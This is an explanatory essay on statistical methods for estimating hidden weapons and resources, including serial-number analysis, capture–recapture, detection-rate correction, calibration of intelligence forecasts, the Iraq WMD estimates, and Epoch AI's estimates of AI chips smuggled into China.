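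In fact the factory was ahead of schedule. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) subtracts the drones Iran had supplied from Ukrainian counts of launches, and estimates that the factory built at least the airframes of 2,300 drones between April and December 2023, or 256 a month. At that rate it would have made about 1,000 between early July and late October, so the serial number implied only about 40% of that. *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (Kyiv Independent), citing CNN, gives a similar total of 2,738 drones for all of 2023.

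Part of the gap probably came from drones numbered in other series, since at least one had a number starting with K. The drone in the wreckage, number 421, was also probably well behind the newest drone when it fell. According to UNITED24 Media, numbers in the Ы series had passed 2,600 by February 2024. That is an increase of nearly 2,200 in about four months, faster than Albright and colleagues think the factory was producing drones at the time.

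### Overlap between sources

Missile sites don't have serial numbers, but analysts can compare lists of them. Suppose satellites have found 60 sites and agents have reported 50, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is:

60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The agents reported 50 sites, including 20 of the 60 that the satellites found, or one-third. If they also reported one-third of all the sites, the total is 150. The two lists together contain 90 different sites, so the estimate implies another 60 that are on neither list.

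Ecologists invented this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. As the mathematics magazine Plus explains, they catch some animals, tag and release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. A small overlap makes the estimate sensitive to luck. If the lists had shared 15 sites instead of 20, the estimate would have been 200, and with 25 it would have been 120.

The method works if finding a site with one source makes it no more or less likely that the other source will find it. The table shows what can happen otherwise, for a rival that really has 200 sites:

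| | Satellites find | Agents find | On both lists | Estimate | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site equally easy to find | 60 | 60 | 18 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Both sources find the same easy sites | 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 0.6 |
| Each source finds a different kind of site | 60 | 60 | 10 | 360 | 1.8 |

In the second row, 80 of the sites are big bases that each source has a 60% chance of finding, and the other 120 are well hidden, with a 10% chance. The big bases make up most of both lists, so the overlap is large and the analysts conclude that they have found most of the sites. Their estimate of 120 is closer to the true total than the 90 sites they have seen, but it is 80 too low. If the rival also had 100 sites that neither source could ever find, the estimate would stay at 120.

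In the third row, half the sites are above ground and half are in tunnels. Satellites find 50% of the sites above ground and 10% of those in tunnels, while agents find 10% of the sites above ground and 50% of those in tunnels. The overlap is small because the two sources tend to find different kinds of site, so the estimate is much too high.

Mistakes in comparing the lists matter just as much. Suppose five of the 20 shared sites in the original example appear under different names and nobody notices that they match. The overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 200. If the agents instead copied ten extra sites from a leaked satellite report, their list would grow to 60 and the overlap to 30, and the estimate would fall to 120.

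With three or more lists, analysts can test for some of these patterns. But Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every version of the method needs an assumption about the items missing from every list, and that nobody can test this assumption from the lists themselves.

### Deaths in Kosovo

Researchers have used the method to count people killed in wars. Lists of the dead are usually incomplete, for reasons that include destroyed institutions, danger to field workers and communities that distrust people collecting data (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019). These problems could easily keep some victims off every list, which would make the estimate too low.

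The Kosovo war of 1998–99 is a rare case where estimates from partial samples can be checked. A talk at the 2012 annual meeting of AAAS, an American scientific society, compared three accounts of the deaths. Paul Spiegel and Peter Salama surveyed households and estimated about 12,000 deaths (95% interval 5,500 to 18,300). Patrick Ball and colleagues matched lists that together named about 4,400 Albanians killed between March and June 1999, and used the overlaps to estimate a total of about 10,400 (95% interval 9,000 to 12,100). The third account, the Kosovo Memory Book, was a years-long effort to record every victim by name.

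The Memory Book seems to be nearly complete. Ball and Krüger (2014), in *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, compared it with ten other databases and thought it very unlikely that more than a few tens of deaths were missing. Ball was checking a record that would be used to judge his own earlier estimate, but the economist Michael Spagat (2014) also reviewed it and found that adding even a large share of the doubtful cases the project had set aside would make no noticeable difference.

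The three accounts cover different periods and groups of people, so dividing one total by another would be misleading. Spagat compared them like for like and, according to Plus, found that both the survey and the overlap estimate agreed well with the Memory Book. The overlap method therefore estimated the total fairly well from lists that named fewer than half of the victims.

Hidden weapons are harder to count than victims of killings. Serbian forces moved some of the bodies to secret graves, but the victims had relatives who wanted people to know about them and who could talk to several organisations. Hardly anyone who knows about a secret depot has a similar reason to report it, and those who do may all know about the same depot.

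The overlaps between lists can also be biased in both directions at once. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Multiple Systems Estimation* considers victims whose families report to a human rights organisation and a church but not to the state. The organisation's list will then overlap too little with the state's and too much with the church's. An intelligence service has the same problem if its agents come mostly from the rival's political opposition.

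### Dividing by the detection rate

Counting soldiers in a crowd gives analysts neither serial numbers nor lists to match. If they know the detection rate p, they can still divide their count by it. For 100 missiles seen:

| Detection rate p | Estimated total | Total if p is really 0.05 lower | Total if p is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 667 | 400 |
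| 0.4 | 250 | 286 | 222 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 133 | 118 |

A small error in p, the estimated share of missiles that analysts have seen, hardly changes the estimate of the total when they have seen most of them, but it can double that estimate when they have seen only a tenth.

Uncertainty about p also stretches the range of totals upwards. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. The corresponding totals are 1,000, 250 and 143 missiles, which average 464. Lowering p from 0.4 to 0.1 adds 750 missiles, while raising it to 0.7 removes only 107. Analysts who use the average p of 0.4 and report 250 missiles leave out most of the risk that the stockpile is very large.

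Other evidence can rule out some of the high totals. If a material balance shows that the rival could have made at most 600 missiles, p can't be 0.1. The average of the other two totals is 196, less than half the average of all three, which is 464.

The overlap method measures p, the detection rate. When agents report 20 of the 60 sites on the satellite list, their detection rate is 20/60, and dividing the 50 sites they reported in all by that rate gives an estimated total of 150. Without a second list, analysts need another way to measure p.

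**Seeded tests** estimate p by having analysts search for a known number of items. A government could hide 50 dummy missiles in its own countryside and have its analysts search for them as they would search a rival's territory. If they found 15, p would be about 0.3. But 50 dummies is a small sample, so a 90% interval for p would run from about 0.21 to 0.41. If the analysts had seen 100 of the rival's missiles, that interval would put the total between about 240 and 485. The rival may also be better at hiding missiles than the people who hid the dummies, which would make the test's p too high and the estimated total too low.

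**Audits** check a random part of the real territory much more thoroughly than usual. Suppose an intensive search of 30 randomly chosen areas finds 40 missiles, and the routine search had found 12 of them, so its p is again 0.3. If the intensive search also missed some missiles, the true p is lower. Random choice matters because collectors who pick the areas themselves tend to pick the ones they know.

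Programmes disclosed later provide the most realistic measurements of p, the fraction detected, but p can vary widely even within one case. In Cuba in 1962, the Americans photographed 79% of the medium-range missiles but accounted for only 14–24% of the Soviet troops. If they had estimated 8,000 troops and divided by the missile rate of 0.79, they would have got about 10,000, when there were nearly 42,000. They confirmed none of the nuclear warheads, so no correction of this kind could have estimated the total number of warheads.

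Even much smaller differences matter. *Violent Deaths in Kosovo*, a set of conference slides, compares the Memory Book with the deaths documented for the overlap estimate, by age:

| Age | Documented for the overlap estimate | Kosovo Memory Book | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 114 | 489 | 0.23 |
| 15–49 | 1,094 | 5,989 | 0.18 |

These numbers are well below the 4,400 people on the lists, probably because many entries had no age, so the numbers don't show the overall detection rate. But if researchers had known the rate only for children and applied it to adults, they would have estimated 1,094 / 0.233 = 4,700 deaths, which is 22% too low.

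### What a rival can do about it

The choice of method depends mostly on the kind of evidence available. Serial numbers suit mass-produced weapons that break apart on a battlefield or are captured. Overlap between sources suits fixed sites that analysts can tell apart, provided the sources are independent. Dividing by p can work for almost anything, including troops and smuggled AI chips, but only if somebody has measured p under similar conditions.

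Analysts should also consider whether the rival knows how they are counting. A rival can defeat serial-number analysis by numbering its weapons at random and keeping a secret list of which number belongs to which weapon. It is easier to start from a high number, as the German party that became the Nazi Party did when it began its membership numbers at 501 to look bigger. The spread formula would correct for that, because it doesn't depend on the starting number.

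Serial numbers are useful to the owner, so hiding them has drawbacks. Germany needed them to trace faults and order spare parts. After 1940 it replaced the tank makers' names with codes for security, but it kept numbering the tanks in order. One Krupp factory filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code in its place.

Russia seems to have been more careful with its Kh-101 cruise missiles. Long War Journal (2022) reported that digits in their serial numbers probably identified the batch and the missile's place in it. The Kyiv Post later reported that Russia had changed the numbering system to mislead Ukrainian estimates of its stockpile. Under the old system, one missile's number would have dated it to the eighth quarter of 2018, which is impossible because a year has only four quarters.

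A false serial number does the most damage when it is the only one analysts have. With k = 1 the formula becomes 2m − 1, so it roughly doubles any exaggeration. According to the book *Rocket Men*, as quoted by the blogger Cook, the Soviet Union put an inflated serial number on a Bison bomber at a Moscow parade, which led American intelligence to expect 400 Bisons. The evidence for this story is thin. The usual explanation for the overestimate, which CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* also gives, is the repeated fly-past at the 1955 air show.

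False sites raise an overlap estimate more easily than they lower it. In the example with lists of 60 and 50, a rival could show ten fake sites to the satellites and describe ten different ones to the agents. The estimate would rise from 150 to 70 × 60 / 20 = 210. Showing the same ten fakes to both sources would lower it only to 70 × 60 / 30 = 140. A rival that wants a low estimate would do better to hide a whole group of real sites from both sources.

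A measured detection rate can become outdated when a rival changes its habits. Suppose a rival has 250 missiles and analysts have correctly measured the detection rate at 0.4, so they count 100 and estimate 250. If the rival then starts moving its missiles only at night and the rate falls to 0.2, the analysts will count 50 and, still dividing by 0.4, estimate 125. They may even report that the rival has got rid of half its missiles.

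## Calibrating and stating the estimate

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land exiles in Cuba had "a fair chance" of success. The general who wrote the report, David Gray, meant odds of about 30% and assumed readers would take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Even a stockpile estimate based on good counting can fail if readers can't tell how sure the analysts are. The analysts may not know how sure they should be either. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

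### The American standard

American agencies have a common rulebook for wording their judgements, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The National Intelligence University traces it to the September 2001 attacks and the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainty, and the directive followed in 2007. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and gives each likelihood term a range:

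| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the basis for a judgement, including how many good sources the analysts have and how well they understand the subject. Someone can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence that a general has a 50% chance of staging a coup. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

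Analysts must describe the quality of their evidence, including its age, the source's access and motives, and the possibility of deception. ODNI also strongly encourages them to summarise which sources matter most to the main judgements. Analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In 1968 such a rule would have required the CIA to state its belief that Hanoi would not rely on Sihanoukville, and to explain how its tonnage estimate would change if that belief were wrong.

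The directive gives much less guidance on quantities. Its likelihood terms apply to an "event or development", and it doesn't require analysts to give a range or to say how likely the true number is to fall inside one. If an analyst writes "the rival probably has 100 to 500 tons", the directive's table implies a 55–80% chance that the total is in that range. The reader can't tell whether the remaining 20–45% chance means 90 tons, 5,000 tons or none.

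A confidence level doesn't show how far the true number could fall outside the estimated range. American agencies had low confidence in their November 2026 estimate that Iran had 1,500–2,500 missiles, but a general couldn't tell from that whether to worry about 5,000.

A clearer statement would give a median, a 90% interval and the reasons for doubt. For example, analysts could write that their median estimate is 1,500 missiles, with a 90% chance that the number is between 700 and 3,200. In a separate sentence, they could add that they have low confidence in these figures because most of the evidence comes from one defector who left two years ago. The confirmed, probable and possible tallies can go underneath.

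### How good the forecasts have been

Analysts who say "90%" should be right nine times in ten, and the only way to check is to compare many such forecasts with what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this with 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa from a Canadian government unit. For about six years, the unit's 15 analysts had attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts in internal drafts of their reports, and outside experts later judged the outcomes.

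The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. If an analyst says 90%, the score is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The Canadian forecasts averaged 0.074, which is very good, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%.

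Their errors came mostly from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they said, and events that they called unlikely happened less often, particularly when the question was hard or important to policy. Mandel and Barnes then tried to correct this by making each forecast more extreme:

corrected probability = f^a / [f^a + (1 − f)^a]

Here *f* is the original probability, and a value of *a* above 1 pushes it towards 0 or 100%. The best fit was *a* = 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. The correction reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But the researchers chose *a* to fit the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and they warned other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own record.

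A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, started from 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could score 2,013. Those forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. The forecasts were again very well calibrated, though somewhat underconfident.

American reports did much worse in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018). Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and asked experienced analysts to read each report and estimate the probability it implied. Only a third of the events that these readers put at 60–80% happened. The typical gap was about 31 percentage points. A prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies was more accurate on the same questions, with an average error of 0.30, against 0.42 for the reports.

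Some of this error probably came from vague writing. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. If one reader takes a passage to mean 20% and another 70%, nobody can say how well calibrated its author was.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study and reports the worst results. It collected over 63,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true a little under 60% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

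Officials who first spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a worthwhile gain for so little reading, but they still did worse than someone who always says 50%.

Friedman also found a bias towards saying yes. In one experiment, half the officials estimated the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. A minister who asks for the chance that a rival has more than 1,000 missiles may therefore get a higher figure than one who asks for the chance that it has fewer and subtracts the answer from 100%.

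These studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Managers and colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication, while Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly and alone. The Canadian analysts also largely chose what to forecast, so they could leave out events they knew little about. Friedman's officials had to answer the questions they were given. An analyst whose minister wants to know the size of a hidden stockpile has managers and colleagues to review the estimate, but can't choose the question.

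### From yes-or-no questions to quantities

Nearly all this evidence is about events that either happen or don't, and the same is true of newer tests. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, points out that a well-known benchmark for AI forecasters has only yes-or-no questions.

In principle, estimating a quantity means answering a long series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rival has more than 500 missiles, or more than 1,000. Someone whose answers to all of them are well calibrated has a well-calibrated estimate. But a forecaster who is asked only about the 500 mark gets the same score for the same answer whether the rival has 600 missiles or 6,000.

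People also seem to be worse at giving a range directly than at giving its two ends separately. Mandelkern and a co-author describe an experiment in which people gave 80% intervals for unknown quantities. When they named a range directly, it contained the true value only 39% of the time. When they instead gave one number they were 90% sure was too high and another they were 90% sure was too low, which should have produced the same range, the true value fell between them 57% of the time.

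Intelligence analysts can be overconfident too. Seventy analysts who took a commercial training course were overconfident in the ranges they gave beforehand and better calibrated afterwards, but the course had a different effect on yes-or-no questions.

So it would be a mistake to apply a correction for forecasts of events to estimates of quantities. The Canadian correction makes forecasts more extreme, so applying it to both ends of a 90% interval would relabel the interval as 99.7%. The experiment with ranges suggests that the interval's real chance of containing the true quantity could be nearer 50%.

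### Testing intervals

The simplest check is a coverage test, which counts how often past intervals contained the true value. If an estimator gives 20 intervals at 90% confidence, about 18 should contain it. A well-calibrated estimator would get 15 or fewer by chance only 4% of the time, so a score that low is a fair reason for suspicion. With five intervals the test is nearly useless, because an estimator whose "90%" intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting all five right.

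It also helps to record whether each miss was above or below the range. Estimates are too low if the true figure is repeatedly above the range, and the ranges are too narrow if it repeatedly falls outside them on both sides.

Wohlstetter's 51 predictions of Soviet forces provide a rough test of how often estimated ranges contain the actual figure. The actual figure was inside the range in only nine cases, or 18%, and above it in the other 42. Nobody had called these ranges 90% intervals, but a reader who treated the high figure as a ceiling would usually have been wrong.

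A coverage test is easy to cheat. An analyst who gives a range from one missile to a billion nine times, and an absurdly narrow range the tenth time, will have perfect 90% coverage and will have told nobody anything. A scoring rule can prevent this by charging for width as well as for misses. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, where each unit is a doubling, a suitable rule for 90% intervals is:

score = width + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside

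Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores when the rival really has 1,000 missiles:

| Interval | Width in doublings | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350–450 | 0.4 | 23.0 | 23.4 |
| 400–900 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 250–2,000 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10–100,000 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |

With a factor of 20, analysts can expect to score best by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the top of the range by a tenth of a doubling always loses 0.1 points, but it avoids a 2-point penalty if the truth is higher still. The change is worthwhile only if the chance of a higher truth is more than 5%, so analysts should put the top where they think 5% of the probability lies above it. By the same reasoning, they should put the bottom where they think 5% lies below it.

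The rule doesn't work for a stockpile of zero, so analysts should give a separate probability that the stockpile exists, which can be graded with the Brier score.

The main obstacle to calibration is that analysts rarely learn the true size of a stockpile. Election forecasters can check their predictions on election night. The CIA learned what had passed through Sihanoukville only because a Cambodian officer had kept the paperwork, and China has still not said how many warheads it has.

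### Correcting from a short record

Suppose an intelligence service finds five old estimates of hidden stockpiles that it can now check against reliable data, and their error ratios are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4. Its analysts have just estimated that a rival has 1,000 missiles, and they need to decide how far to raise that number.

In base-2 logarithms the five errors are −1.74, −1.00, −0.51, −0.15 and 0.49. They average −0.58, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.67. (This is the geometric mean.) Dividing by it gives:

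1,000 / 0.67 ≈ 1,500 missiles

It would be easy to stop there and publish 1,500. But the five errors differ widely, with a standard deviation of 0.842 doublings, and the new estimate could go as wrong as any of them. For a 90% interval the margin is:

2.132 × 0.842 × √(1 + 1/5) = 1.97 doublings

The 2.132 comes from Student's t-distribution. With many cases it would be 1.645, but five cases give only a rough estimate of how much the errors vary. The 1/5 allows for uncertainty in the average. Going 1.97 doublings either way from 1,500 gives a range of roughly 380 to 5,900 missiles.

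The case for any correction is weak. The same data are consistent with a correction factor anywhere from 0.86 to 2.6, a range that includes 1, or no correction. Unbiased estimators would produce a record at least this lopsided, in either direction, about one time in five. Analysts who already had some reason to think their service's average error was small could sensibly apply only part of the correction, for an estimate of perhaps 1,300.

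Fifty past estimates with the same average and spread would narrow the correction factor to between 1.3 and 1.7, but the interval for the new case would still run from about 560 to 4,000 because individual estimates vary so much. With only five cases, the analysts have better grounds for publishing a wide range than for moving the middle of it.

The choice of cases can matter more than the arithmetic. The British estimate of Soviet nerve agent in 1986 was about 9.3 times the amount that Russia later declared. Adding this case to the other five raises the geometric mean to 1.04, which removes the upward correction, and widens the interval to between about 70 and 13,000 missiles. Someone who wants a higher estimate can exclude the case by arguing that a chemical stockpile is nothing like a missile force, and someone who wants a lower one can include it by arguing that it is exactly what a hidden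 stockpile looks like. The service should therefore choose the cases before anyone calculates the result.

Analysts also need to check that they aren't correcting the same error twice. If the old estimates were too low because they left out undiscovered depots, and the new one already uses the overlap between sources to allow for those depots, raising it by another 50% would be a mistake. Mandel and Barnes mention a related danger, that readers may have learned to adjust for a source's habits themselves. If a minister has been adding half to every figure for years, the service should tell her when it starts making that adjustment itself.

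### Iraq, 1991 and 2002

American intelligence on Iraq changed after a serious underestimate, and the next major estimate was wrong in the opposite direction.

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, the agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had found no formal, coordinated weapons programme. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the agencies learned after the war that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. In 1995 the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, Hussein Kamil, defected and revealed previously unknown work on the nerve agent VX. In 1998 inspectors found Iraqi air force documents indicating that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran in the 1980s than it had claimed.

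The documents mattered because the chemical estimate was largely a material balance. If Iraq had used fewer munitions, more should have been left over, and Iraq couldn't account for them. In 1999 the agencies put the stockpile at 10 to 100 tons of agent and thought Iraq could make another 200 tons from chemicals it also couldn't account for. These figures were based on gaps in the paperwork of a country that had just lost a war, and nobody had seen the agent.

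In October 2002 the estimate rose to at least 100 tons, the top of the old range, and possibly 500. The agencies also said that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year. *Case Study* describes the reasoning behind this. Satellite pictures showed tanker trucks of a type that had carried chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying them again. Because there were many trucks, the analysts concluded that the army must already have chemical weapons, and therefore that Iraq must have restarted production.

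Each inference depended on the one before. If all three had been 80% likely, given the previous one, the conclusion would have been:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

The agencies stated the estimate with high confidence, an example of what the commission calls "layering", or building one judgement on another without carrying the doubt forward. The first judgement was wrong, and imagery analysts later concluded that the activity at one of the most suspicious sites was ordinary maintenance and supply work. Traffic may also have appeared to increase partly because the United States more than doubled its imagery collection on Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, which many analysts didn't know.

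Before 1991, analysts underestimated a large programme that Iraq had hidden from them, so when they later found nothing, they took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding things again. *Case Study* concludes that they had shifted the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed, reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme.

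Part of that reaction was sound. The earlier failure was good evidence that Iraq could hide things, so a fruitless search was weaker evidence against a stockpile than analysts had once thought. But finding nothing could not make a stockpile more likely. Suppose analysts start out 80% sure of a hidden stockpile, and each year's search has an independent 30% chance of finding it if it exists. After five years with no find, they should be only 40% sure. If Iraq hides things so well that the yearly chance is only 5%, they should be 76% sure. Even if concealment were perfect, they should still be 80% sure.

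A formula like the one for the five old estimates wouldn't have helped them either. The 1991 surprise was a single case, so it gave no measure of spread. It also concerned a nuclear programme's progress, which had no obvious bearing on tons of nerve agent. Multiplying the 1999 range by 1.5 would have given 15 to 150 tons, which is further from the truth, and no multiplier could have reduced a positive estimate to the true figure of zero.

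A separate probability that there was no stockpile could have helped. Analysts in 2002 would probably have made it small, but even at 5%, their 90% interval would have had to start at zero instead of 100 tons, and every reader would have seen that there might be no stockpile.

The commission thought the analysts' starting assumption was reasonable, given Iraq's past behaviour, and that even a source close to Saddam Hussein would have left doubts. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements. The analysts also admitted in the estimate that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, but the same sentence included the figure of 500 tons, and people remembered the tonnage.

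Much of the doubt did not appear in the public version. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts and finds that the CIA had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. The public version also omitted the table of confidence levels and the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes.

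The swing after 1991 resembled the earlier swing to low missile forecasts after the missile gap. In both cases, officials had been embarrassed by one kind of error and then erred in the opposite direction. A written record of past errors is useful partly because it would help officials remember the older errors as well as the latest one.

### Belief and precaution

Analysts working on the October 2002 estimate knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards the worst case. Wanting to protect soldiers from nerve gas was understandable, but *Case Study* points out that the analysts didn't tell readers they were leaning that way. When the CIA wrote a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, it did say that the analysis was deliberately aggressive.

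Caution of this kind can be calculated separately. Suppose that each missile by which a planning figure is too low costs a, and each missile by which it is too high costs b. Raising the figure by one missile saves a if the true number is higher and wastes b if it isn't. It is worth going on until the two balance:

a × P(true number is higher) = b × P(true number is not higher)

That happens at the a/(a + b) quantile, the number that the true stockpile has a probability of a/(a + b) of not exceeding. For the estimate of 1,500 missiles from the five-case record, the planning figures are:

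| Cost of understating : overstating | Quantile | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 820 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1,500 |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 2,700 |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 4,000 |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 5,900 |

A general who believes a rival has about 1,500 missiles may be right to buy enough interceptors for 4,000. The gap between the two numbers will grow with the uncertainty of the estimate.

Analysts should publish the planning figure beside the median, not in place of it. If they publish 2,700 as their estimate without saying that it includes a margin, a general who also thinks that understating is four times as bad as overstating will add the same margin again and plan for about 5,000. Planning for that many would make sense only if understating were about 14 times as bad.

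Different readers need different planning figures. Suppose the analysts of 2002 had given Iraq a 60% chance of having a chemical stockpile and, if it had one, a median of 150 tons with a 90% interval of 30 to 750. The overall median, counting the 40% chance of no stockpile, is about 60 tons. An officer ordering protective suits, for whom a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus, should plan for about 230 tons. An official deciding whether the stockpile justifies a war might think that overstating it is four times as bad as understating it, and the figure for that official is zero. The second calculation is cruder, because the harm done by an unjustified war isn't proportional to the tons overstated, but 230 tons is plainly the wrong figure for the official.

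## Undisclosed computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The fullest attempt to estimate how many chips they have moved is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China in breach of American rules by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

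### Made, owned, installed or rented

A company's or country's stockpile of chips can mean the chips it has bought, the ones it has plugged in, or the ones it can use, and these numbers can be very different.

New chips take time to install. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, chips sold in the last three months make up about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold, so a three-month installation delay leaves about that share idle.

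The gap between the chips a company owns and the chips it uses is larger still. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but a count of the chips it owned would have been near zero.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. American rules have mostly restricted where chips go, not who uses them, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules, as an investor quoted in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* pointed out. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 excludes these rented chips, so it understates the foreign computing power available to Chinese companies, even if it is exactly right about smuggling.

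Epoch converts every chip into H100-equivalents by its rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that suits AI. An older A100 counts as 0.32, and each of the newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems counts as 2.53. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15. A stockpile of 50,000 chips can equal anything from 7,500 to 126,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the model.

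### Few makers and large electricity bills

Hidden chips are easier to bound than hidden rifles because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI tracks how much of TSMC's processor output, its packaging and the memory each chip designer uses, which sets a limit:

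finished chips ≤ the smallest of (processors made, packages available, memory available / memory per chip)

If suppliers deliver 1.2 million processors, packaging for 1 million chips and memory for 800,000, the designer can finish at most 800,000 chips. Allied analysts overestimated V-1 production because they missed a similar bottleneck.

By the same reasoning, what China can make for itself is also limited. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Memory is currently the main constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

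A worldwide balance is much less useful for finding smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures for 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could also be traced, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

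The upper limit of 3.36 million smuggled chips is about seven times Epoch's own median estimate of 466,000. One million would be a tighter limit, but a 5% error in total production would raise or lower it by a million chips.

Electricity use provides a separate check. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch derived its figure of 1.74 million from that. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services, gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method 384,000. Two sensible methods can thus disagree by almost a third, even for a company that publishes its power use and isn't trying to hide its computing capacity.

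Companies also estimate each other's stockpiles. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic had reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud services that year. Epoch offers several innocent explanations for the discrepancy, such as Anthropic's cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but it also treats the memo as a possibly biased estimate by a competitor and widens its range for Anthropic's capacity to 1.0–1.9 gigawatts.

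### The alleged cases

Epoch made two estimates of smuggling, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. For the first, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and left out attempts known to have failed. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate and that the cases cover about 25% of all smuggling. The obvious calculation is:

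282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 900,000

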